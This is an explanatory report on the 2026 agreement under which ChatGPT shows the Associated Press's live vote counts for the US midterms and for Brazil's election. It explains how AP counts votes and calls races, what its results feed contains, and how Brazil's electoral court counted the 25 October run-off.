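# Associated Press election results in ChatGPT in the 2026 US and Brazilian elections

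## What OpenAI and the Associated Press agreed

On 27 May 2026 the Associated Press (AP), a not-for-profit news agency, announced that it would supply its American election results to OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI announced the same day that it would provide AP's live vote counts in the United States and Brazil from the autumn. Brazil voted for its president, Congress and state governments on 4 October. The United States held its midterms on 3 November, for the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many state and local offices.

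In American elections, local officials count the ballots, but no federal office adds up their figures on election night, so AP collects them and sells the totals to newspapers, broadcasters and websites. Brazil does not need AP to do this because its Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs the elections and publishes the official count. OpenAI reported that during the 2024 American election, ChatGPT sent people who asked for results to news sources such as AP and Reuters. Under the 2026 agreement, OpenAI shows AP's figures directly in ChatGPT, so it is now responsible for presenting incomplete counts correctly.

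### Count, call, forecast and certified result

Much of what can go wrong in such a service comes from confusing four kinds of statement about an election.

A vote count is the total number of votes reported so far for each candidate. If Candidate A has 520,000 votes and Candidate B has 480,000, the count alone shows only that A leads by 40,000. Until every ballot is counted, this is a partial count, and readers need the expected vote, an estimate of the final total number of votes, to judge how much of the vote has been counted.

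A race call is a news organisation's declaration that a candidate has won, made before the official result. AP calls a race at "the moment the trailing candidates no longer have a path to victory", according to its *How we declare winners*. If only 30,000 ballots remain in the example, B cannot catch up even by winning every one of them, so arithmetic is enough to call the race. If 300,000 remain, B needs a little over 170,000 of them, or about 57 per cent. Whether B could realistically win that share depends on where the ballots come from and how people there tend to vote, so the call needs judgement. This can take days, as in 2020, when AP declared Joe Biden the winner of the presidential election four days after Election Day.

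A forecast gives the probability of an outcome that is not yet known. For example, a statistical model or a betting market might give candidate A an 80 per cent chance of winning. If candidate B then wins, the forecast may still have been reasonable, but a call for A would have been wrong. AP does not make projections or name "apparent" or "likely" winners.

The certified result is the final one, which election officials confirm days or weeks after the vote. AP's count eventually matches it. According to Google, whose search engine also displays AP's American results, AP adjusts its counts after recounts, adds certified figures as they become available and stops updating once a state has certified. No certified result exists on election night, so a chatbot that writes "A won" that night is implying that the race has been called, even if it has no call to rely on.

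### Two announcements on one day

The companies described the agreement differently. The Associated Press described it in a short press release, *AP adds OpenAI as elections customer* (2026). OpenAI described it in a passage of a longer statement of election policy, *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which the company updated on 20 October.

| | AP's release | OpenAI's page |
|---|---|---|
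| Countries | United States | United States and Brazil |
| Data | "vote count results data" | "live vote counts" |
| Races | National, state, and local races in major American cities | No list |
| Period | 27 May 2026 through the 2028 general election | From autumn 2026, with no end date |
| Products | ChatGPT and "OpenAI's services" | ChatGPT |

Some of these differences are easy to reconcile. AP gave the day of the announcement as the start of its data supply, and OpenAI gave the autumn as the start of its own service, so OpenAI could have received counts from the summer's primary elections without having promised to show them to anyone. The end date matters more because, by AP's account, the agreement runs through the next presidential election, so the midterms were an early use of a service that OpenAI can keep running for two more years.

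AP describes the races as "national, state and local races in major American cities." The limit to major cities probably applies only to the local races, since a U.S. Senate race covers a whole state. On that reading, the agreement would probably cover the Chicago mayoral race but not a small-town council race. AP published no list of cities, so it is unclear which ones count as major.

OpenAI named AP as its source for both countries, but AP mentioned only American elections, in a release about its American count. Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* also reported that the counts would cover Brazil, but this is weak confirmation because the report repeats plans that OpenAI had shared with Axios in advance. OpenAI and AP may have a separate agreement for Brazil, or a single contract of which AP publicised only the American part. The Brazilian figures almost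 certainly come from the TSE, which conducts the official count. It is unclear what, if anything, AP does to them before they reach ChatGPT, and how much delay that adds.

In its October update, OpenAI added that live vote counts appear in ChatGPT "after polls close" and that election officials "remain the authority on voting rules and certified results". The phrase "after polls close" is imprecise because polling hours differ between American states and some states span two time zones. A builder would still have to decide whether counts may appear when the first polling places in a state close or only when the last ones do. OpenAI posted the update sixteen days after Brazil's first round and five days before the date reserved for run-offs. It wrote in the present tense about both countries but did not describe what Brazilian users had seen on 4 October, which limits the update's value as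 evidence about Brazil.

The second point sensibly makes AP the source for the running count and officials the authority on the final one. It doesn't cover the period between them, when most people want to know who has won and only news organisations have declared a result.

OpenAI's election programme also included voting information from the non-profit Democracy Works, security tools for makers of voting systems, watermarks on generated images, a ban on political advertising and, from late October, an operations centre to watch for misuse. OpenAI had already announced much of this, but CyberScoop identified the AP partnership as one of the new elements.

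### Whether the agreement includes race calls

No public source settles whether AP gives OpenAI its race calls along with its counts.

AP's wording gives reason to doubt that its agreement with OpenAI covers race calls. On 2 March 2026 AP announced a similar agreement with Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on future events. In that release, which Kalshi posted on its own site, AP agreed to provide "vote count data and race calls for national and major state elections". Mediaite's *AP Announces It's Teaming Up With Prediction Market Site Kalshi* quoted the same sentence. Less than three months later, AP described what it would give OpenAI and mentioned only the vote count. In both releases AP first says it will provide its US election "results" and then specifies what that means, so the word "results" in the OpenAI release cannot be taken to include calls. OpenAI also wrote of "live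 vote counts" in May and again in October.

There is some evidence the other way. David Scott, the vice president of AP Elections, said in the May release that the agreement would help OpenAI's tools "tell people around the world who Americans have picked to lead the nation". ChatGPT would need a declared winner to do that on election night. But Scott had spoken in almost the same terms about Kalshi, so the remark looks like standard language. ChatGPT could also identify the winner later from a completed count.

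The most direct statement comes from WPXI, a local television station in Pittsburgh. In its *Election 2026* (2026), the reporter Natalie Dreier wrote on the morning of the midterms that "ChatGPT will be using the AP for calling elections". Dreier drew mainly on Politico and on an NBC News interview with Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of civic and strategic risk, but attributed this sentence to neither. It may report something Lawson said about race calls, or it may equally be a loose way of saying that the results come from AP. It is weaker evidence than the wording of AP's own release.

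AP's customers can use its vote count without using its race calls. ABC, CBS, NBC, CNN and Fox News all use AP's count, but their own decision desks, the teams of analysts who decide when a race is over, make the calls, according to TheWrap's *Top News Networks Shift to AP Data for 2026, 2028 Elections*. National Public Radio works with AP on the calls themselves, according to Pratz (2026), in *How NPR makes race calls in the 2026 election*. Google also uses AP's calls, in the running tally of seats that each party holds in Congress. Taking only the count is therefore not unusual, but the networks have their own analysts to make the calls, and OpenAI has not announced a decision desk.

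On balance, the wording suggests that the agreement covers only vote counts. This inference is tentative, because a press release is not a contract and AP may have shortened its description for no particular reason.

ChatGPT could state a winner because AP sent the call as data, because a web search found AP's published call, or because the language model inferred from a large lead that the race was over. The third route is the dangerous one because it turns a partial count into a race call that no news organisation has made. Anyone testing the service cannot tell from a correct answer such as "AP has declared A the winner" which route the information took.

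### An earlier licence and a long list of customers

OpenAI and AP announced an earlier deal in July 2023. OpenAI would license part of AP's text archive, and AP would get access to OpenAI's technology and product expertise, according to an AP story carried by Fortune (2023). They did not disclose the price. Roth reported in *OpenAI will use Associated Press news stories to train its models* that the deal let OpenAI train its models on AP's news stories for two years. That term would have ended in the summer of 2025, and neither company mentioned the licence in its May 2026 announcement. In *How news organizations are using AI*, OpenAI lists AP among the publishers whose journalists use its technology.

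The 2023 licence could not have produced a results service, because a model is trained on an archive months before anyone uses it, and that training cannot include vote counts that change by the minute. Live counts have to reach ChatGPT when a user asks, usually through a results feed, which is a stream of structured data that carries vote counts and related fields from a supplier to its customers. OpenAI calls its arrangement an "integration" and has not described the mechanism, so the feed is an inference, though it is hard to see how else live counts from AP would arrive.

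OpenAI joined many other buyers of AP's election data. AP already supplied Fox News, and in October 2025 it announced that ABC, CBS, NBC and CNN would also take its results. Axios (2025) noted that the 2026 midterms and the 2028 presidential election would be the first since 2016 in which all the major broadcast networks used the same data vendor. CNBC and MS NOW followed, and then Kalshi, which planned to show AP's count beside its own market-based forecasts. AP had set up a separate business unit for election data in 2025, after the number of its election customers grew by 30 per cent from one presidential cycle to the next.

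If AP publishes a wrong figure, ChatGPT and most of American television may repeat it. Comparing ChatGPT's figures with CNN's can show whether ChatGPT reported AP's number accurately, but it can't independently confirm that the number was right.

### What remains undisclosed

Neither company has published the contract or its price. Public information is also incomplete on how the data travels and what OpenAI may do with it, and these gaps matter more to anyone building or assessing such a service.

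Google explains in a help page, apparently from 2024, that it refreshes AP's results about every minute and that sections of its display can differ by up to 30 seconds. The page also lists the kinds of information Google shows, including AP's estimate of how much of the vote is in, and gives reasons why figures may be temporarily missing. OpenAI's announcement page contains nothing comparable. Without a stated update interval, an outside tester who finds ChatGPT ten thousand votes behind AP's website cannot tell a fault from normal delay.

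It is also unclear whether ChatGPT shows the count in a fixed panel filled in by ordinary software or has the language model write the numbers into its own sentences. The model can swap two candidates or change "leads" to "won" even when it has correct data. A fixed panel will not make those errors, though it can be out of date. It is also unknown whether AP requires OpenAI to show a time stamp, the expected vote or AP's name beside each figure. Nor is it known whether developers who build their own products on OpenAI's models receive the counts. AP's phrase "OpenAI's services" would allow that, but OpenAI has mentioned only ChatGPT.

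An error could come from a county clerk's typing, AP's collection of results, the connection between the two companies, or the wording of ChatGPT's reply. The companies also have not disclosed who must correct the error in each case, how quickly, or who is liable if it harms a candidate or a user.

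## How AP counts American votes and declares winners

The American vote counts in ChatGPT start in county and town offices, which follow their own state's rules. AP says there are more than 10,000 of these jurisdictions. They release results in different formats and at different speeds, and many states do not keep an up-to-date statewide total. According to an AP article in Newsday, without the agency some results might not appear online for days or weeks, and others would be scattered across hundreds of local websites.

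AP first counted a presidential election in 1848, two years after its founding as a news cooperative, according to AP's *Our role in U.S. Elections*. The count requires a person in nearly every county. Few newspapers or broadcasters could afford that alone, but an agency can spread the cost over all its customers. AP has no official role in elections, and its count has no legal force.

### From the county office to the customer

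Most of what AP has published about its procedure describes the 2024 election. About 5,000 people took part in the count that year, according to Meir's *How does AP count the vote?*. The staffing figures below are from 2024, and those for 2026 may differ.

AP starts before Election Day by asking state and local offices how many absentee ballots voters have requested and how many people have voted early. AP later uses these figures, which contain no results, to estimate turnout.

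When the polls close, AP has about 4,000 vote count reporters in place, most at county election offices and the rest in important cities and towns. They are temporary freelancers, though about half of those who worked on the previous general election had at least ten years' experience. Officials in many places can post a printed results tape at the polling place, according to MIT Election Lab's *Election return reporting*, so someone there may see a total before it reaches any website. The reporters phone in the totals or submit them electronically.

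Between 800 and 1,000 vote entry clerks take the reporters' phone calls and type the figures into AP's system. They ask each reporter whether the county has had any problems, and they question totals that look unusual.

Other clerks copy results from official websites. AP also runs software that extracts figures from those sites, and it takes direct data feeds where election offices offer them. California offers one and publishes technical instructions for developers in its Secretary of State's *Election Night Data Feed Guide*. Some offices have sent AP only a faxed or emailed receipt from a ballot scanner. AP converts all this material into its own common format before checking it.

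AP aims to have at least two sources of vote totals for every county and often has three or more. On the night of a general election it can have five or six, and it uses whichever is the most recent and accurate. Comparing the sources catches mistakes that affect only one of them, such as a reporter swapping two candidates' totals or a state accidentally putting test figures on its website. Comparing them helps less when a county gets its own total wrong, because the county's website, the state's feed and AP's reporter may all repeat the mistake.

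AP's system also tests each figure as a clerk enters it. If a candidate's total exceeds the number of registered voters in the county, the system stops the clerk, who has to check it again. If a total differs sharply from the county's voting history, the clerk must confirm it with a supervisor. Dozens of other automated tests check for inconsistencies, and full-time analysts watch the results as they come in. The system alerts them whenever a new candidate takes the lead, so they can check that the change is real. These checks work best against implausible numbers. If a clerk types 1,200 instead of 2,100 in a county where either total would be normal, the error is harder to catch, at least until a second source arrives.

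AP then sends the results to its customers, making up to 21,000 race updates an hour in a general election. A candidate's total can fall because counties and AP sometimes correct mistakes. A developer who assumes that totals only go up will reject some of these corrections.

### What a customer receives

AP delivers the results through an API, an interface through which one program requests data from another. According to a guide for developers (AP, 2016), the customer's software first requests the races it wants and receives their details, vote counts and race calls, along with a link for its next request. When the software uses that link, AP's system returns only the races that have changed since the previous request, with a new link. The software repeats this throughout the night. AP (2020) described the same routine, in which customers ask for updates "at regular intervals".

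Under this design, the customer decides how often to request updates. If OpenAI uses it, ChatGPT's results could lag because of OpenAI's request schedule, even when AP's figures are current. The customer must also merge each batch of changes into its stored copy of the results. If it loses a batch, the races in that batch keep their old figures until they next change, while all other races look normal.

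The public descriptions, together with records of the feed from 2021, give a fairly full picture of what a customer gets.

| Information | What it contains | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Race and candidate details | Office, state, type of election, names | The service attaches votes to the wrong race |
| Vote count | Votes for each candidate, for the whole race and for smaller areas | The service has no result to show |
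| Race call | The declared winner, or the candidates who advance to a run-off | The service guesses a winner from the lead |
| Expected vote | AP's estimate of the share of votes counted | A reader cannot tell an early lead from a late one |
| Precincts reporting | The share of voting districts that have sent in results | Little, if the expected vote is present |
| Time of update | When the figures for an area last changed | The service cannot recognise old figures |
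| Test marker | Whether the data are real | The service shows invented votes |

The smaller areas are usually counties. In the six New England states they are townships, according to the documentation of elex, an open-source program for reading AP's feed.

The summaries in the 2016 and 2020 API descriptions do not list the expected vote. Customers can evidently get it, however, because AP publishes it beside its own totals and Google shows it as part of the data it takes from AP. This documentation is several years old, so AP may have renamed or added fields since, and OpenAI may receive only some of them.

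For weeks before an election, AP sends customers randomly generated results so they can check that their graphics display the numbers correctly. In the 2021 records, each race had a field named "test", set to true or false, and another that described the results as "live". A television producer might notice a strange result during a rehearsal, but a chatbot may answer millions of people separately, and nobody at the company might see an answer built on test data. The software therefore has to exclude any results marked as tests.

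It is unclear whether OpenAI receives AP's race calls. AP sells its results as "Vote Count", and on a page advertising its election data in 2024, it wrote that "With the Vote Count comes AP's race calls". AP may have meant that product when it described its agreement with OpenAI, in which case OpenAI would receive the race calls too. This possibility makes the question more evenly balanced than it would be based only on AP's press releases about OpenAI and Kalshi.

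### How AP estimates the expected vote

AP estimates turnout by starting with the turnout at a comparable past election and adjusting for what it knows about the current one, especially the early vote. In AP's example, it might estimate that a state's turnout in 2022 would be 103 per cent of its turnout in 2018. If 2 million people voted in 2018, the estimate would be 2.06 million, and a count of 1,236,000 votes would be 60 per cent of it.

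AP refines the estimate as it learns more. Some states report how many people voted in person on Election Day, and the returns show whether turnout is higher or lower than AP expected. If AP raises its estimate in the example to 2.2 million, the same 1,236,000 votes fall to 56 per cent of the estimated total, even though no votes have been removed. A chatbot that compared its answers from before and after the change might wrongly conclude that there was a problem with the count.

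Officials often publish a different measure, the percentage of precincts reporting, which is the share of these small voting districts that have sent in at least some results. It is a reasonable guide to how much of the vote is in for states that do not report early votes separately, but it can mislead elsewhere. Some jurisdictions report all their early votes as if they came from a single precinct. A precinct can also release part of its results and still have ballots to count, and postal ballots can arrive after Election Day. A race can therefore gain votes after 99 per cent or more of precincts have reported. AP supplies both measures but uses the expected vote on its own maps and in its news reports. If a chatbot finds "99 per cent reporting" on a county website and AP's estimate of 85 per cent in its feed, both figures may be right because they measure different things.

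### How AP decides that a race is over

In 2026, as in 2024, AP's basic test for declaring a winner was that the trailing candidates could no longer catch up. AP's David Scott said in an interview for PBS News Hour Classroom's *Monitoring the midterms* (2026), "Our certainty is our standard". By then AP had declared winners in more than 11,000 races in that year's primaries.

About 60 people worked on the team that calls races in 2024, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Who won* (2024). They start with the vote count and an estimate of how many ballots remain, then consider voter registration, early voting, past elections and each state's rules for releasing results. In the tightest races, they may ask election officials how many ballots are left, if any. Scott told Meir in *How does AP call races?* that every member of the team has to agree to the call in the most important and closest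 contests at the top of the ballot.

The order in which a state counts its ballots can matter as much as the size of the lead. Since 2020, Democrats have cast most postal votes nationally and Republicans most of the votes at polling places on Election Day. AP explains in OPB's *The AP has called winners in elections for more than 170 years* (2024) that if a state counts Election Day votes first, an early Republican lead may shrink as officials count the postal ballots. If the state counts postal ballots first, the same lead could be the start of a comfortable Republican victory. AP often knows the order from past elections or from officials' plans, and some states label the votes by type. A language model given only two vote totals and a percentage lacks this information.

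AP does not base its calls on other organisations' calls, or on a candidate's claim of victory or concession. It reports such statements by candidates as news, but makes clear that it has not declared a winner. On election night, a web search may return a network's call, a victory speech and AP's count within seconds of each other. If ChatGPT combined them into one sentence, it could credit AP with a call that AP had withheld.

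#### Why AP waits for the polls to close

AP never calls a race before the last scheduled closing time for that race. Before then, a declared winner might discourage some people from voting. But AP publishes vote counts as soon as they are available, which can be as early as the first closing time in a state. In a state that spans two time zones, AP may therefore publish counts for an hour before it will call a statewide race. OpenAI could also show counts from the first closing time, though it has not confirmed that it does.

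The New Hampshire villages of Dixville Notch and Millsfield traditionally open their polls at midnight at the start of Election Day and announce their results once everyone has voted. AP publishes these votes immediately, many hours before any others, so a chatbot could report a leader in New Hampshire that morning based on a handful of ballots.

AP also declares winners in some statewide races as soon as the last polls close, when it may have no counted votes. It uses a survey of voters, together with registration, early voting and the state's voting history, to confirm that a long-standing political pattern has held. In these races, a winner with zero votes is a genuine call, though a developer might reasonably treat it as a fault and hide the result.

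#### Very close races and recounts

AP distinguishes races that are too early to call from races that are too close to call. A race is too early to call when enough uncounted ballots remain to change the result. Since 2019, AP has formally described a race as "too close to call" when officials have counted everything except provisional ballots and late-arriving absentee ballots, and there is still no clear winner. A provisional ballot is one that officials set aside until they have confirmed that the voter was eligible. A user waiting for a winner can usually expect more results that night or that week if a race is too early to call, but may have to wait for the last few disputed or late ballots if it is too close.

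AP may also decline to call a race if the top two candidates are less than half a percentage point apart, according to rules reprinted by WBUR (2024). For state legislatures, where districts are small, it may decline to call a race on election night if the margin is below 2 percentage points or 100 votes. The team has discretion in applying these limits, so a developer cannot assume that every race above half a point has a winner. Recounts are probably a major reason for the half-point limit. Several states, including Florida and Pennsylvania, order one at about that margin, and a recount can change a very small lead. AP's most famous refusal to call a race came in 2000, when it judged the Florida margin between George W. Bush and Al Gore too close to name the next president.

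AP's rules for close races in 2026 appear to be the same, but the evidence for the exact thresholds dates from 2024.

### From VoteCast to the AP Voter Poll

AP's main change for 2026 was to its survey of voters. From 2018 to 2024 it used VoteCast, which NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, conducted for AP, Fox News, PBS NewsHour and *The Wall Street Journal*. In 2024, NORC surveyed more than 121,000 voters across all 50 states and nearly 19,000 registered people who had decided not to vote, according to AP-NORC's *Assessing AP VoteCast 2024* (2025). VoteCast let AP see who had voted for whom before officials had released many results. It was most useful in states where one party was well ahead, because AP could check that nothing unexpected had happened. Any survey is too uncertain to settle a race within a point or two, so AP has to wait for votes in those races.

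AP replaced VoteCast with the AP Voter Poll, which the research firm SSRS first ran in 2025. The new survey combines VoteCast's methods with those of a traditional exit poll, in which interviewers question people as they leave polling places. AP explained the plan for the midterms in WGAU's *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* (2026).

SSRS would interview about 75,000 voters in all 50 states between 22 October and 3 November. It drew many of them at random from state lists of registered voters and invited them by post to answer online or by phone. Others came from two panels, one that SSRS had recruited by random sampling and one that recruits partly through internet advertising. On Election Day, SSRS would again contact people who had not yet voted when they took the survey, to confirm their final choice. Interviewers would also question about 25,000 more people at polling places in 15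 states, including Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas. SSRS would then combine the two sets of interviews.

On election night, PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported a survey of about 80,000 voters, well short of the planned 100,000. The lower figure may cover only the interviews SSRS had processed by then, or SSRS may have reached fewer people than it hoped.

AP presents the new poll mainly as a way to explain why people voted as they did. AP used its old survey, VoteCast, to help call races when polls closed, so it presumably uses the new poll for that too.

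AP shares the poll with ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox News, NBC and MS NOW. Of these networks, only Fox had been a VoteCast sponsor. The networks also use AP's vote count, so if AP and three of them name the same winner, a chatbot should not treat this as four independent confirmations.

A chatbot could also mistake the poll's findings for election results. AP scheduled the first findings for 5 p.m. Eastern time on Election Day, while people were still voting. They come from interviews but can include percentages for each party among young voters or other groups. A chatbot that finds them in a news article should not use them to answer a question about who is winning.

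### What the 99.9 per cent figure measures

AP says that it was 99.9 per cent accurate in 2024, when it declared winners in nearly 7,000 races. This figure measures the accuracy of those declarations, not of the vote counts that AP publishes and ChatGPT displays. On a page for its vote count product, AP labelled the number "race call accuracy", and it described the same figure for 2020 as its accuracy "in calling U.S. races".

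One-tenth of one per cent of 7,000 calls is about seven mistakes, or between four and ten, since AP rounded the figure to one decimal place. AP also says that it correctly called every 2024 race for president, governor, the Senate and the House of Representatives. The mistakes must therefore have come in less prominent contests, such as state legislative races, ballot measures and local elections, for which a ChatGPT user is least likely to find a second source.

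AP has elsewhere given a total of just over 5,000 contested races for 2024, and the other 2,000 or so may have had only one candidate. AP can hardly get an uncontested race wrong, so including them would make its record look slightly better. Seven mistakes in 5,000 races is an error rate of 0.14 per cent, so accuracy would still round to 99.9 per cent without them.

AP's caution also helps the accuracy figure. AP can wait to call a close race until officials may have counted every ballot, and a late call doesn't lower the figure. That is the right incentive for a news agency, but it means that users can't tell from the figure how soon a winner will be available. It is also unclear whether AP counts a call as wrong if it withdraws the call before the result is certified, or only if the wrong winner still stands at the end.

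AP's claims about the vote totals are less precise. It says that people almost always catch mistakes within a few minutes, and that an error rarely lasts for hours. This is plausible given the number of checks, but it doesn't show how often mistakes occur. At the peak of 21,000 updates an hour, a mistake in one update in 10,000 would send customers about two wrong figures every hour. AP could correct both within minutes and keep its 99.9 per cent accuracy in calling races, but some people who asked ChatGPT for the vote count in those minutes would receive a wrong number.

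## How Brazil's results are counted and reported

In Brazil, newspapers, broadcasters and chatbots all start from the same official figures, those of the Superior Electoral Court (TSE).

### From the voting machine to the public total

Brazilians vote on electronic machines. The electoral court had more than 473,000 in place for the run-off on 25 October 2026, according to *TSE contabiliza 34,3 mil votos após as 17h no 2º turno* (Balduino, 2026). Each machine serves one polling section, the smallest unit of the count, and recorded about 270 votes on average.

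The voting machines have no internet connection. When voting ends, poll workers close each machine, and it prints a report, the *boletim de urna*, with each candidate's total and the number of blank and spoiled votes. This takes about ten minutes. The workers post a copy at the polling place, and election staff send a digital copy to the TSE over the court's own network. The court's computers add up the reports, and the court publishes new totals throughout the evening.

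Parties and other outsiders can check the count by collecting printed reports from polling places and comparing them with the figures the TSE publishes for the same sections. If someone changed a total while it was being sent to the court, the two figures would differ. The reports cannot show whether a machine recorded each vote correctly, because they list totals, not individual ballots. Critics of the machines focus on this limitation.

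The TSE measures progress by the share of sections it has counted. This shows how much of the vote has been counted much better than the similar American "precincts reporting" figure does, because a Brazilian voting machine reports all its votes at once and Brazil has no postal voting. The TSE therefore does not need an estimate of turnout like AP's expected vote. Sections vary in size, so 70 per cent of sections may hold slightly more or less than 70 per cent of the votes.

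### What AP can add to an official count

AP has much less to contribute in Brazil than in the United States because Brazil already has a national count. AP could send reporters to photograph voting machine reports, but it has announced no plan to do so, and there would be little point because the court publishes the same figures within hours.

AP probably takes its Brazilian figures from the TSE, directly or through another company, though neither AP nor OpenAI has confirmed this. AP could then convert them into the format it uses for American races, so that OpenAI needs only one connection for both countries. It could also standardise candidates' names and catch damaged files. This would help developers, but it would not make the count faster or more complete, and each extra step can add delay. AP's total would also repeat any mistake in the TSE's, so it would not be an independent check.

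The doubt over whether OpenAI receives AP's race calls matters less in Brazil, because the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) names the winner itself. CBS News' *Lula wins fourth term as Brazil's president, beating Flávio Bolsonaro in runoff* (2026) attributed President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's "unassailable lead" to the court. ChatGPT can attribute a Brazilian winner to the TSE on election night once the court announces the result.

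### The majority rule

A presidential candidate wins in the first round only with more than half of the valid votes, which exclude blank and spoiled ones. Otherwise the top two candidates go to a run-off. In the first round on 4 October 2026, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, a son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, won about 47 per cent and Lula about 45 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Lula re-elected Brazilian president in runoff* (2026). Flávio Bolsonaro would have won under the rules of most American races, but in Brazil he went to a run-off against Lula and lost.

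During a first-round count, the leader's share therefore matters more than the size of the lead. Suppose the court has counted 70 per cent of the valid votes and a candidate has 48 per cent of them. Those votes make up 33.6 per cent of the final total (0.70 × 48). To avoid a run-off, the candidate needs just over 16.4 more points from the remaining 30 per cent. That is about 54.7 per cent of the remaining votes (16.4 ÷ 30), nearly seven points above the candidate's share so far.

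If the candidate still has 48 per cent when 90 per cent of the votes are in, the required share of the rest rises to 68 per cent. A chatbot can do this arithmetic reliably, but it has to allow for the difference between the share of sections counted and the share of votes counted. If the court has counted 70 per cent of sections but those sections hold 75 per cent of the votes, a candidate with 48 per cent so far needs 56 per cent of the rest.

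Using all votes instead of valid votes can also produce a wrong answer. If 100 people vote and 48 choose A, 44 choose B and 8 leave their ballots blank, A has 48 per cent of all votes but 52.2 per cent of the valid ones, and wins outright. In the 2026 run-off, Lula won 51.79 per cent of the valid votes. His winning margin implies about 124 million valid votes, while Jornal de Brasília's *Com 100% das seções totalizadas, Lula teve 51,79% e Flávio, 48,21%* (2026) put the total number of votes at 128,236,074. A chatbot that divided Lula's votes by that larger figure would give him almost exactly 50 per cent, which could make it unclear whether he had a majority.

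The majority rule also applies to state governors. In the Senate, each state filled two seats in 2026, and the two candidates with the most votes won, with or without a majority. Candidates for the lower house win seats under a proportional system that depends partly on their party's total vote, so a candidate can lose to someone with fewer votes. A service that applied one rule to every Brazilian race would get some winners wrong.

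### The run-off count of 25 October

Live results were unusually hard to report in the run-off. Voting was due to end at 17:00 Brasília time, but a few minutes later Cristiano Zanin, a Supreme Court justice, extended it to 19:00 at polling sections that had not yet closed their machines. Both campaigns had asked for more time, Lula's because of transport problems and Flávio Bolsonaro's because of heavy rain in parts of four states.

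The TSE's results page already showed results from 0.25 per cent of polling sections at 17:06, according to Nery (2026), in *TSE paralisa contagem de votos após decisão de Zanin de estender votação*. The court then paused the count. At 19:00 it resumed receiving reports from voting machines, adding up votes and publishing totals, according to Brasil de Fato's *TSE retoma apuração dos resultados do segundo turno; acompanhe* (2026). Kassio Nunes Marques, the TSE's president, said the court had never extended voting hours before.

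OpenAI had promised to show counts "after polls close". A service that treated 17:00 as a fixed closing time could have shown a tiny partial count for nearly two hours while some people were still voting. It might also have treated the unchanged total as a sign of a broken connection. The correct answer during that time was that the court had paused the count. That information would have come from news reports, since a results feed might carry only the old numbers.

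Terra's *Saiba quais foram os momentos de virada na apuração do 2º turno* (2026) recorded the lead changes after the count resumed. The Rio Times, an English-language news site, published snapshots of the count in Silva's *Lula Edges Ahead in Brazil's Resumed Count* (2026) and Santos's *Lula Leads Split Brazil, 99.9% Counted* (2026).

| Brasília time | Sections counted | State of the race | Source |
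|---|---|---|---|
| 19:00 | – | Lula ahead | Terra |
| 19:44 | 13.35% | Lula ahead, 50.05% to 49.95% | Silva |
| 19:45 | 13.35% | Flávio Bolsonaro ahead | Terra |
| 20:25 | 47.24% | Lula ahead again | Terra |
| 21:10 | – | Lula mathematically certain to win | Terra |
| 21:58 | 99.98% | Lula ahead, 51.78% to 48.22% | Santos |

With 13.35 per cent counted, the two outlets named different leaders within a minute of each other. Lula's lead in Silva's snapshot was only about 17,000 votes out of some 16.5 million, so a single update could have reversed it without changing the percentage much. One outlet may also have made a mistake. A chatbot searching the web at 19:46 could have found both reports, but it would have needed the exact time of each update, as well as the percentage, to choose between them.

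Between 19:45 and 20:25 the court added about 34 per cent of all sections to the count, or roughly 4,000 machines and a million votes a minute. An answer based on figures five minutes old would have left out about five million votes, more than Lula's final margin. An out-of-date answer can therefore be wrong about who is leading, even though every number in it was correct when the court published it.

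#### Why the lead changed

An early lead in Brazil can disappear because regions vote differently and report at different speeds. In the 2022 run-off, Jair Bolsonaro led until the court had counted about two-thirds of the sections. Lula then overtook him as more votes arrived from the Northeast, where Lula is strongest.

The 2026 figures fit a similar pattern. The candidates were practically level when Lula retook the lead at 20:25. He finished with 51.79 per cent, so he must have won about 53.4 per cent of the votes counted after that, assuming the later sections were of average size. He therefore did better in the sections that reported late than in those that reported early.

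BBC News Brasil's *Os números que mostram de onde vieram os 10 milhões de votos* (2026) attributed Lula's victory to a larger lead in the Northeast, smaller deficits in the big south-eastern states and a reversal in Minas Gerais. It compared the two rounds, so it cannot show which region's votes arrived last on 25 October, but it does confirm that the regions differed enough for the order to matter. A chatbot should therefore avoid describing a change of lead during the count as voters "moving" from one candidate to the other, since everyone had voted before most of the count began.

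#### From a certain winner to a final result

Terra described Lula as mathematically re-elected at 21:10. A candidate is mathematically elected when their lead is larger than the number of votes left to count, which is a stricter standard than AP's. If Lula's lead was already close to its final size, the court must have counted about 96 per cent of the votes by then.

Santos reported at 21:58 that Lula had won but that the TSE had not yet declared a winner. Lula led by 4.4 million votes, and only about 95 machines, with perhaps 26,000 votes between them, were outstanding. So for most of an hour, a chatbot could have truthfully said that Lula could not be overtaken, but not that the TSE had declared him the winner.

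Later that evening, Nunes Marques, the court's president, telephoned both candidates with the result and confirmed Lula's re-election to reporters, according to Senado Notícias' *Presidente do TSE confirma reeleição de Lula e faz balanço do pleito* (2026), published at 23:31. A complete margin was available by 00:14. O Dia's *Diferença de Lula para Flávio foi de 4.430.191 votos* (2026) reported it as 4,430,191 votes, larger than in 2014 or 2022. The court had thus counted almost every section within three hours of resuming.

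After the count is complete, the court still has to hear challenges, and it normally certifies the winners in December. Flávio Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for the election to be annulled over the extension of voting hours, according to an AP report published by PBS News, *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026).

Balduino reports that Brazilians cast 34,393 votes after 17:00, all but 1,994 of them before 18:00. Some of these voters were already in the queue at 17:00 and would have voted without the extension. Even if all 34,393 votes had gone to Lula, removing them would leave him nearly 4.4 million votes ahead. Whether the extension was lawful is a separate question for the courts. A chatbot can report both that Lula won the count and that his opponent is contesting the election.

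### Whether the court's chatbot rules cover results

The TSE also regulates what chatbots may say about candidates. Its Resolution 23.755 of 2026 bars AI providers from ranking or recommending candidates, or offering opinions that favour or harm them, even if a user asks, according to Bahia Notícias' *Chatbots de IA ignoram normas do TSE e tentam influenciar eleitores*.

The ban on ranking candidates probably does not stop ChatGPT from reporting the TSE's figures, though read literally it could cover a list that puts candidates in order of votes. The court is unlikely to have meant that, because it publishes such a list itself, and a vote count records what voters chose, while the reported ban concerns a chatbot's own judgement of who is better. Bahia Notícias' account of the resolution does not mention vote counts, and only the full text or a ruling by the court could confirm this inference.

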